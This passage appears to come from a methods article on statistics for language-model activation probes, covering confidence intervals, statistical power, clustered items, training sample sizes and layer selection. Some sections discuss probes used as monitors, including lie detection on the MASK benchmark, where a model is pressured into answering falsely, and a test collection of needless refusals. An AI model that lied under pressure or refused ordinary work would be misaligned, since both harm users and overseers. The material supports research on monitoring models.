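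Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new test set from the existing one at random, allowing repeats, and compute the AUROC again. After doing this thousands of times, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports such intervals for probes on Mistral. On the GSM8K maths problems, one probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training items and 0.57 on its test items, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79. That result is compatible with both a useless probe and a fairly good one. Some other cells of the experiment had no interval, because positive items were so rare that some of the random test sets contained none.

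### When a score at chance means little

A wide interval also makes a failed probe hard to interpret. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the example of an auditor who tests whether a model encodes gender. On 100 sentences, few of which mention gender, the probe's AUROC is 0.55. The model may not encode gender, or the test may be too small to detect that it does.

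To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know how much the AUROC varies when the probe performs at chance. Hai and Li give the variance in that case as (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀), the formula behind the last column of the table above. With 50 sentences in each class, the standard error is 0.058, so a probe at chance will often score 0.55. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 130 items in each class.

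Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". They also show that a test needs many more items when only some of them carry the signal. Halving the share of sentences that mention gender roughly quadruples the number of sentences the auditor needs.

### Why the spread across folds is misleading

Researchers with few labelled items often use cross-validation, which tests every item once, instead of a separate test set. A cross-validated accuracy from 100 items can't be much more precise than an accuracy from a separate test set of 100.

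Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, measured how far off cross-validated scores are in brain imaging. They cross-validated classifiers on part of each dataset and compared the scores with the accuracy on held-out data. Across several kinds of scan, the scores were typically off by up to about 10 points in either direction.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used simulated data to show that small samples alone can produce errors of this size. The data were random points from two overlapping groups, placed so that a linear classifier would be right 75% of the time. Varoquaux cross-validated classifiers on samples of different sizes and compared each estimated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new points. With samples of 100 points, the errors in the estimates were similar to those on real brain data.

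Even a perfectly independent test of that size would have an error of about 7 points for a 90% interval, compared with the 8.5 points given earlier for a 95% interval. Cross-validation has a larger error because the classifier changes with the training sample and, in real data, because scans from the same person or session resemble one another. Among 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux collected from reviews and a literature search, the median sample size was 89.

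Researchers often miss this error because they estimate it from the spread of scores across folds. With five folds, they divide the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, as if they had run five independent experiments. But any two of the five classifiers share three quarters of their training items, and each item that tests one classifier helps train the other four. An unusual sample can push all five scores in the same direction, and the spread won't show it. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals based on the spread were at best about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Repeating the split 50 times makes the average a little more stable, but dividing by √50 would make the interval far too narrow, because the repeats add no new items.

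When scores have large errors, trying several versions of an analysis can also produce a high score by chance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that the true accuracy of any classifier was 50%. Almost 50 reasonable versions of the analysis scored between 44% and 52% with all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% with only four.

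New items for a language model are easy to produce, so researchers can usually set aside a few thousand for one final test instead of relying on cross-validation for the final score.

### Comparing two predictors on the same items

Most probe studies also need to show that the probe beats a baseline. The difference between their scores has its own standard error, which is smaller when both are tested on the same items, because an unusually easy or hard set of items affects both scores.

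Suppose a probe is right on 156 of 200 items and a baseline on 140, a gap of 8 percentage points. If they were tested on separate sets of 200 items, the gap would not be significant (p = 0.07). Suppose instead that they were tested on the same items, and that both are right on 128 and both wrong on 32. These 160 items don't help determine which predictor is better. On the other 40, the probe alone is right 28 times and the baseline alone 12 times.

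McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily arise if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. With b items that only the first predictor gets right and c that only the second does, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the value is 16² / 40 = 6.4 (p = 0.01), so the same 8-point gap is now significant.

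The number of items needed depends on the gap in accuracy, g, and on the share of items where exactly one predictor is right, d:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

This gives 80% power at the 5% significance level. The table uses d = 0.20. For comparison, it also shows how many items each predictor would need if they were tested on separate sets and the weaker one had an accuracy of 75%.

| Gap in accuracy | Same items for both | Separate items, for each predictor |
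|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 250 |
| 5 points | 626 | 1,094 |
| 3 points | 1,742 | 3,135 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items. Fewer items are needed when the predictors agree more often. If they disagree on only 10% of items, detecting a 5-point gap takes 312 items instead of 626. Miller's example for a 3-point gap needs only 969 questions because it gives each answer a graded score between 0 and 1, and differences between graded scores vary less than differences between right-or-wrong scores.

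DeLong's test is the usual paired method for comparing AUROCs. *Pinocchio* (2026) used it on 1,953 examples to compare a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty with several baselines. The AUROC gap between the method and the best baseline was 0.21, and their confidence intervals were far apart. When the gap is smaller, the two intervals can overlap even though the difference is significant, so researchers should report an interval for the difference itself.

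Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many items are needed to detect a difference between two predictors' AUROCs, starting from an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 36 to 142 items in each class, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 909 to 3,709. The lower figures apply when the scores are continuous, as a probe's are, and the two predictors' scores are strongly correlated. With continuous scores, raising that correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the required sample by 68%.

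The first systematic attempt to plan probe studies this way was *On the data requirements of probing* (2022). It proposed that researchers run a small pilot, measure the gap between two probes, and put half of that gap into a generalisation bound. The bound limits how far a trained classifier can be from the best possible one, given the number of training items. Solving it for the number of items gives the recommended training set size, and the test set is a quarter as large. The paper used McNemar's test only to check that the recommended samples had at least 80% power.

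The recommended sample sizes were sufficient, but mainly because they were so large. One comparison asked whether a probe could predict the tense of a sentence better from BERT, an early language model, than from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. With 16,384 training items, a test set of 1,024 items was too small and 4,096 was enough. The bound recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training items, depending on the pilot. The recommendation grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is fourteen times larger if the pilot happens to find a gap of 0.9 points instead of 3.4. Calculating the power of McNemar's test directly suits this purpose better, although it also depends on a guess about the gap. It covers only the test set, so the training set needs a separate calculation.

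### A probe against an entropy baseline

For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of four physics problems. The problems within each family differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, each problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also gives the area of the laboratory floor, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers all four correctly, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer is almost two thirds lower for the largest floor than for the smallest.

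Mishra and colleagues labelled a family "sensitive" if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. They trained a logistic probe to predict this label from the activation at the prompt's last token, averaged over the four versions. The main baseline was a classifier trained only on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next.

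The comparison covered 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. The probe's AUROC was 0.760 and the baseline's was 0.727, a difference of +0.033. To get a 95% interval for the difference, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of families and scored both predictors on each sample. The interval ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the probe could be much better than the baseline or somewhat worse.

The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.055. Detecting a true gap of 0.033 with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.012, which would take roughly 22 times as many families, or about 2,900. Mishra and colleagues also say that their sample is too small to detect gaps of 0.03 to 0.05, though large enough for the gaps of 0.11 or more between the probe and weaker baselines. If they had compared the probe only with a classifier that reads the words of the prompt, which scored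 0.651, the activations would have seemed clearly worth using. The choice of baseline therefore affects how many items a study needs.

Evaluating the probe and the baseline on the same test set narrowed the interval less than such pairing often does. The researchers found an interval of ±0.108, and the Hanley-McNeil formula gives about ±0.117 for separate test sets of the same size. The probe and the baseline probably made many of their errors on different families.

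Other measures are also inconclusive. With false alarms capped at 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 50 of the 70 sensitive families and the entropy baseline missed 45. Adding activations to a baseline that combines nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain runs from −0.001 to +0.137.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a fixed probe on 15 families that they built after training it, and it reached an AUROC of 0.820. That score alone doesn't establish a replication, because the new families were of two types, one mostly sensitive and the other mostly not, and a probe could score well by telling the types apart. Within the types, the AUROC was 0.667 and 0.688. The 0.667 comes from two sensitive and three stable families, which form only six pairs, and the probe ordered four of them correctly.

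The same study used McNemar's test to compare two models on the same families. Only Qwen was sensitive on 42 families, and only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, was sensitive on 9. The statistic is 33² / 51, or 21.35, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. A difference that large is easy to detect with this many families.

### Items that share a template

Mishra and colleagues resampled whole families, each containing the four versions of one problem, so their intervals account for the similarity between versions. But 71% of the families were built from a template similar to another family's. Training on families similar to the test families may have raised the probe's score. The similarity also means that the families are not fully independent, so the intervals should probably be wider than reported.

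Researchers often build items from templates, for example by putting different names or numbers into one sentence. If the probe gets one item from a template right, it is likely to get the others right too, and each further item adds less information. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of items per template, and r is the correlation between items from the same template, measured on whether the probe gets them right. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. This equals the full number of items when r = 0 and falls to the number of templates when r = 1.

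Suppose 1,000 items come from 100 templates and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the items give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. For an accuracy of 75%, the 95% interval is ±5.2 points instead of ±2.7. The table shows other ways to build a test set with the same r.

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
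| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |

Writing 90 more items for each of the 100 templates makes the test set ten times larger but adds the equivalent of only 56 independent items. Writing new templates adds far more. Clustering also makes comparisons between predictors less precise. If their disagreements cluster by template just as strongly, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 2,300 items instead of 626.

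Correlations of this size occur in practice. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic models, allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. That corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error became three times as large, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

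*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.17, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15, so the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. The published intervals were therefore less than half as wide as they should have been. The main effects kept the same direction when the analysis treated each prompt as one observation, so the mistake affected the stated precision more than the conclusions.

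The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters in the bootstrap, or to use a standard error that allows for clusters, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can compute. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used a cluster bootstrap for probes that detect wrong answers to medical questions, keeping the correct and incorrect versions of each fact together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resampled each question together with all its paraphrases. Both the cluster bootstrap and the clustered standard error can still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, such as only a dozen templates.

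### When the claim is about models

When a claim is about models in general, each model counts as one observation no matter how many prompts it answers, just as each person does in a brain-wide association study.

Suppose researchers test a type of probe on six models and its AUROC varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average AUROC is 0.08 / √6, or 0.033, and with so few models the 95% interval is about ±0.08. More prompts per model would make each of the six scores more precise, but wouldn't reduce the real differences between the models.

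If a probe beats its baseline on all five models in a study, the 95% confidence interval for the share of models on which it would do so extends down to 48%. If it does so on all ten models in a larger study, the lower limit is 69%. Both figures assume the models are a random sample, but researchers usually choose popular ones that are easy to run.

Correlations across models are especially uncertain. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 models the answers of 272 students to one psychological questionnaire and asked the models to predict the students' answers to others. Larger models exaggerated the links between traits, such as that between loneliness and low life satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues also measured how closely the models' internal directions for the traits matched the pattern of correlations in the human data. Models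 with a closer match exaggerated the links more (correlation 0.68).

The sample size for that correlation is 14, the number of models, not 272 or the many thousands of answers. When the researchers resampled the models, the 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.87. Even that wide interval is probably too narrow, because the 14 models come from only two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and share much of their design and training. Hsu and colleagues say that the interval doesn't show whether the relation holds in other families. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven models with instruction training and 0.17 among the seven without it, but with so few models the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

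One model can greatly change a correlation computed across only a few. *MTI* (2026), a study of AI agents' temperament, reported a correlation of −0.70 between two traits across ten models (p = 0.025). When the only model without instruction training was removed, the correlation weakened to −0.41 (p = 0.27). Leaving out each model in turn is a quick check for this problem. Hsu and colleagues did this, and their correlation stayed between 0.58 and 0.74, so it didn't depend on a single model.

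Resampling can't make up for a shortage of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared forecasts from up to 29 models, with about 9,240 question-model pairs in its largest set. It computed its intervals by resampling the models. The paper notes that this shows how much a correlation depends on which models were chosen, but doesn't add more models.

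## How many labelled items does it take to train a probe?

The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes 8,192 numbers as input for each item, but the study has only 100 items. Each item is a prompt that sets values in conflict, labelled by whether the model gave a particular type of response, which it did on 42 of them. With far more weights than items, it is easy to fit the training labels perfectly. Predicting new items requires weights that reflect a real difference between the classes, and small samples give poor estimates of thousands of weights.

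### The cost of many dimensions

A simplified case shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the activations of positive and negative items form two round clouds in p dimensions, one for each entry of the activation. Within each cloud, every entry varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the clouds are a distance d apart. A researcher labels n items, half from each class, and uses the difference between the two class averages as the probe's weights. The accuracy on new items is then about

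Φ( d² / (2√(d² + 4p/n)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula is a special case of a theorem that Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved for a classifier that assigns each item to the nearer class average.

The term 4p/n comes from error in the estimated averages. Each average covers n/2 items, so it has a variance of 2/n in each dimension. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n per dimension, or 4p/n over all p dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 items, this is 164, while the squared distance between the centres is only 9 if d = 3. The estimated direction is then mostly error and points about 77 degrees away from the right one. With 10,000 items, the angle shrinks to 23 degrees.

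The table gives the expected accuracy for d = 3. A probe that knew both centres exactly would be right 93% of the time.

| Dimensions | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 63% | 81% | 92% |
| 500 | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| 50 | 91% | 93% | 93% |

For a given d, accuracy depends only on the ratio of dimensions to items, so reaching the same accuracy with ten times as many dimensions takes ten times as many items.

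Fan and Fan also simulated less tidy data, resembling measurements of gene activity in tumours. About 90 of the 4,500 entries differed between the classes, many of them only slightly, and the classifier had 30 training items per class. It misclassified 25% of new items when it used every entry, but 1.5% when it used only the 30 or so entries that differed most clearly in the training items. Selecting entries this way works well if a few of them account for most of the difference between the classes, but less well if the difference is spread thinly over thousands of hidden units.

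### What regularisation does

Probes on real activations usually do better than the first row of the table suggests, because many entries rise and fall together and most of the variation lies along far fewer than 4,096 directions. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the weights most along directions in which the training items vary little, so those directions add little error. If the penalty reduces 4,096 dimensions to the equivalent of 50 and leaves the difference between the classes intact, the expected accuracy with 100 items rises from 63% to 91%. But if that difference lies along a direction with little variation, the penalty suppresses it too.

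*Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that when the two classes form round clouds of equal size, the best penalty is infinite at every sample size. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference between the class averages, and only the direction matters for ranking items. A weaker penalty lets the direction shift to fit individual training items, which adds error.

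This may explain a result in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, which trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles. On the style furthest from a textbook, the difference-of-averages probe beat the logistic probe by 0.07 AUROC on average. The paper attributes this to the logistic probe's penalty, which it says tied the probe too closely to the training text. But a very strong penalty would produce the difference-of-averages probe, so the penalty may instead have been too weak.

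Researchers usually try several penalties and keep the one that works best on held-out items. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty within the training part of each fold, so the items used for scoring don't affect the choice. That leaves 80 items to train each probe. With 8,192 dimensions and d = 3, the formula gives an accuracy of 59%, so the study depends heavily on how much the penalty can reduce the effective number of dimensions.

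### Learning curves for three concepts

Nobody knows d or the effective number of dimensions in advance. Researchers can instead plot a learning curve, which shows a probe's test score as the training sample grows. Checkervarty (2026) did this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* for three concepts that a developer might want to monitor in conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

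Checkervarty trained linear probes on activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, with eight random draws at each sample size. Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 other conversations from 14 collections, four each for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and six for instruction-following, and then repeated the main experiment on three smaller models.

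A curve counted as saturated at the smallest size after which no further doubling of the training set added more than 0.01 AUROC. When the writing models received a description of the kinds of conversation in the test, the high-stakes curves saturated at 110–170 items and the harmful curves at 110–350. Two of the four instruction curves saturated at 350 items, and the other two were still rising at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 items to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes, at most 0.055 for the harmful probes, and between 0.076 and 0.208 for the instruction probes.

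To compare the curves on one scale, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n training items, L is the level at which the curve starts, U is the level it approaches and k is the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of items at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median m was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. Half of the improvement is seldom enough, and if k = 1, reaching 90% of it takes nine times as many items, or about 200 for the first two concepts and 1,500 for instruction.

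The half-gain size, m, depended mainly on the concept the probe had to detect. Across 383 curves, the test collection explained 42–45% of the variance in log m, and most of that came from the concept. The writing model, the monitored model and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. Individual estimates are rough. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten.

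High-stakes probes needed the least data on all four models, though the amount varied by model. Probes for harmfulness were still improving at 590 labelled items on two of the smaller models. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, probes never learned to detect instruction-following.

These counts also leave out the separate set of labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. That set had 290 labelled items for harmful, 404 for instruction and 1,908 for high-stakes. A researcher with only 80 labelled items in total would have to decide when to stop training without such a set, and might end up with a worse probe.

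### Why instruction-following needs more items

A probe for instruction-following could need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because what it learns from one kind doesn't help with the others. Checkervarty designed a test to distinguish between these explanations.

Each test collection represents one kind of conversation. The instruction-following collections include one with needless refusals, one with answers that contradict a document the user supplied, and one with replies that answer the previous question again. For each collection, Checkervarty trained probes on that kind alone, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind. The table shows the medians for conversations written by language models.

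| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the same kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC after training on one kind and testing on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A probe learned a single kind of item about equally fast under all three concepts. The concepts differed mainly in how much items of one kind helped the probe with another. Almost any high-stakes conversation helped with the rest, while for instruction-following, most items from other kinds helped little. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size, on a log scale, to this difference, or 66% with real conversations instead of generated ones.

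The result leads to a rule for planning. Suppose a concept has K kinds, and let T be the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and is tested on the others. The half-gain size for the mixture is then roughly the half-gain size for one kind multiplied by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, items of any kind can replace items of any other, and R is 1. If T is 0.5 (chance), every kind needs its own items, and R equals K. For real instruction conversations, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 5.1. Multiplying R by the half-gain size for one kind, 17, predicts that the mixture needs about 87 items, and the measured figure was 75. The predicted multiplier was within a factor of two of the measured one on 12 of the 14 real collections, but on only 8 of the 13 generated collections that allowed a comparison.

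If refusals behave like instruction-following, 500 refused prompts about weapons may train a worse general refusal probe than 100 refused prompts spread over ten topics. Researchers can check this with little effort before labelling more items by training a probe on one topic and testing it on the others.

### Why behaviour may need more than text

Checkervarty's labels describe conversations that Gemma, the monitored model, only read. The replies came from other sources, so the labels don't record Gemma's own behaviour. The instruction-following label comes closest, because it describes what an assistant other than Gemma did.

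Probes often detect properties of a text more accurately than they predict a model's behaviour. Checkervarty's probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts when trained on conversations from the test collections themselves. Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly usually score lower. For example, Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an average of 0.84 over three maths datasets for one small model.

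In the model of two round clouds, a lower AUROC means the clouds are closer together. A probe with exactly the right direction has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2). For a probe trained on n items, d²/√(d² + 4p/n) replaces d in that formula. The table shows the resulting number of training items a probe needs to come within 0.05 of the best possible AUROC.

| Best possible AUROC | Distance d | Items with 50 effective dimensions | Items with 500 effective dimensions |
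|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.0 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.84 | 1.4 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 340 | 3,400 |

A weak signal can therefore take about ten times as many items as a strong one, even with the same number of dimensions. The training sizes already reported for behaviour (about 160 items for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and often fewer than 1,000 for Ashok and May) are consistent with this. Neither result shows that a few dozen items would be enough to predict behaviour, as they sometimes are for high-stakes text.

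### When the behaviour is rare

A developer who wants to catch a model lying may have thousands of honest answers and only a few lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra negative items, such as these honest answers, help. They trained probes on one to ten positive items with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had.

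One task was to detect whether an email was spam, a property of the text, from Gemma-2-9B's activations. The other was about the model's behaviour and used MASK, an honesty benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answered a neutral question correctly, and then a second prompt pressured it to answer falsely. The probe used activations from this final answer, so it detected a lie as the model told it rather than predicting it.

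Extra negatives raised AUROC mainly when there were few positives. With one to ten positives, training on all 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised AUROC on spam by an average of 0.045. On MASK, using all 340 negatives raised it by an average of 0.055. Both averages cover the five probes with the highest AUROC. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on MASK.

Fan and Fan's theorem helps explain why the gain from extra negatives is modest and then disappears. When the classes differ in size, the error term is p(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. For five of each, it is 0.4p. Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2p, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.2p because the average of the five positives is still imprecise. Unlimited negatives help about as much as doubling both classes in a balanced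 set. With d = 3 and 50 effective dimensions, the expected AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.93 for five positives, but by less than 0.003 for 100 positives. The close match with the measured gains is partly luck, since nobody has measured d or the effective dimensions for these tasks.

The extra negatives helped less when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages. They raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and with false alarms limited to 1%, the share of spam that the probes caught fell by 3 percentage points.

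They also tried adding synthetic positives, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading the real spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. Averaging twenty variations on one email gives a precise average for emails like it, which may be far from the average for spam in general.

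Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out. They made the task easier still by testing only on emails that Gemma classified correctly when given a few examples and asked directly. Gemma's own yes-or-no answers would all be right on that test set, so a probe could save computation but couldn't be more accurate.

The test sets were half positive, so they don't show what share of a probe's alarms would be false when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches half of all lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers. On a balanced test set, 98% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 5% would be.

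A balanced test set also needs many positives, which Tyagi and Heimersheim had because they only simulated the shortage. A team with just five known lies could train a probe on all of them, but would then have none left to test it with.

### Linear and neural probes

A neural probe has many more weights to estimate than a linear one, so it should need more training items before its flexibility helps. Several studies of text properties are consistent with this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared five kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. With up to 1,024 training items, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method, including small neural networks and boosted decision trees.

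Flexible probes also have more settings to choose, and very small samples provide little basis for choosing them. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on as few as two items. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the scores could not be used to choose between them.

The number of labelled items needed to train a probe that reads a whole conversation depends partly on how the probe combines the tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that a probe that averages over tokens worked best with small training sets. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, needed more data to reach its best score, but that score was slightly higher. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, and adding only 32 items from the setting where a probe would be used improved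 its performance there.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who compared linear probes with neural probes that had 256 hidden units. On their coding dataset, which had only 458 training problems, the linear probe scored higher than the neural one for all six model settings. It also did well when successes were rare. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved about 14% of the problems, so the probe probably trained on only about 64 successes.

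On a set of competition maths problems with 640 training items, the linear probe also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success rate better than the neural probe did at all three reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the rank correlation was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the neural probe. On the other maths datasets, two of which had thousands of training problems, the linear probe did better in five of nine comparisons, the neural probe did better in three, and they tied in one.

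Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest the drop to 0.11 may mean that information about success becomes less accessible when the model reasons for longer. But a neural probe with 640 training items could fail even if the information were there. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the datasets differ in task and label type as well as size. Training both probes on 640, 2,000 and 6,000 problems from the same dataset would show whether the neural probe performs as well as the other when it has more data.

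More labelled items won't help a linear probe that can't represent the pattern. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe managed 32%. The difference between linear and neural probes is usually far smaller, such as the 0.037 AUROC that a neural probe gained in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*. The larger gap in *Reasoning Theater* may be due more to the attention probe's ability to learn which tokens to read than to a complicated pattern.

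Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, compared linear and more flexible methods over a wider range of sample sizes, using brain scans to sort people into ten groups by age and sex. Linear methods, nonlinear kernel methods and deep networks performed about equally well at every sample size, up to thousands of people. But on pictures of handwritten digits, the kernel methods overtook the linear ones at about 1,000 training images, and on pictures of clothing at about 4,000. The sample size at which flexible methods start to do better therefore depends on the data, and for some datasets it may be larger than any sample researchers have.

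The crossover came earlier for predicting stroke severity. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* found that linear methods did better with 100 patients, neither was clearly better with 300, and deep learning did better with 900. Even then, the advantage was small. In one group of patients, deep learning explained 36% of the variance in severity and logistic regression explained 34%.

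Deep networks can also outperform linear models on small training sets. In *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, a deep network estimated people's ages from brain scans better than a penalised linear regression did, even with only 50 people to train on. Networks designed for images can have an advantage because they are built to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, so they don't have to learn it separately for each position. The entries of a single activation have no such spatial arrangement, so a neural probe has to learn everything from the labelled items.

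## Could the probe score well when there is nothing to find?

A linear probe with more weights than training items can fit any labels perfectly, even labels that someone assigned by tossing a coin. This follows from a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which counts how many labellings a linear classifier can separate. With n items, p entries per activation and one constant, the number is

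2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p)]

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. The formula applies when the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line.

For points in a plane, p is 2. Three points have eight possible labellings, and a straight line can separate all eight. Four points have 16, and a line can separate 14 of them. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that pair opposite corners.

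In general, a probe on activations with p entries can separate every labelling of up to p + 1 items, and exactly half the labellings of twice that many. An activation from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a probe can separate every labelling of 4,097 items and half the labellings of 8,194. Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions doesn't solve the problem in a small study, because a probe can still separate 58% of all labellings of 100 items.

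Training accuracy is therefore uninformative when there are few items. One probe in *Intention Collapse* had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training items but 0.57 on its test items. Testing on held-out items removes this error, because a probe that has memorised random labels is right only half the time on new items. But the held-out score becomes unreliable once the researcher uses those items to make choices about the probe.

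### Picking the best layer

Suppose the activations have no relation to the behaviour. A researcher trains one probe on each of 32 layers and tests them all on the same 100 items, half of them positive. Each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. If the layers' scores are independent, the highest of the 32 will average 2.07 standard errors above 50%, or about 60%. There is a 77% chance that at least one layer reaches 59%. That score would pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level if only one layer had been tested.

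Researchers often choose the token position and regularization penalty as well as the layer. Trying four positions and five penalties at each of 32 layers gives 640 versions of the probe. The table shows the average score the best version would get on pure noise if all versions were independent.

| Versions compared | 100 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
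| 32 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 640 | 65% | 55% | 52% |

A language model's layers are not independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar activations, and their probes tend to get the same items right. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of r, the best layer's average excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the best of 32 layers scores about 55% on average, instead of the 60% expected from independent layers.

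Because activations at adjacent layers are similar, a probe that scores well at one layer through a lucky choice of test items will usually score well at the next few layers too. Scores of 59% at ten adjacent layers are therefore much weaker evidence than the same score in ten separate experiments.

### The dead salmon

Brain-imaging researchers run one test per voxel, so they face the same problem on a larger scale. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by putting a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal while a photograph was on display with its signal during rest.

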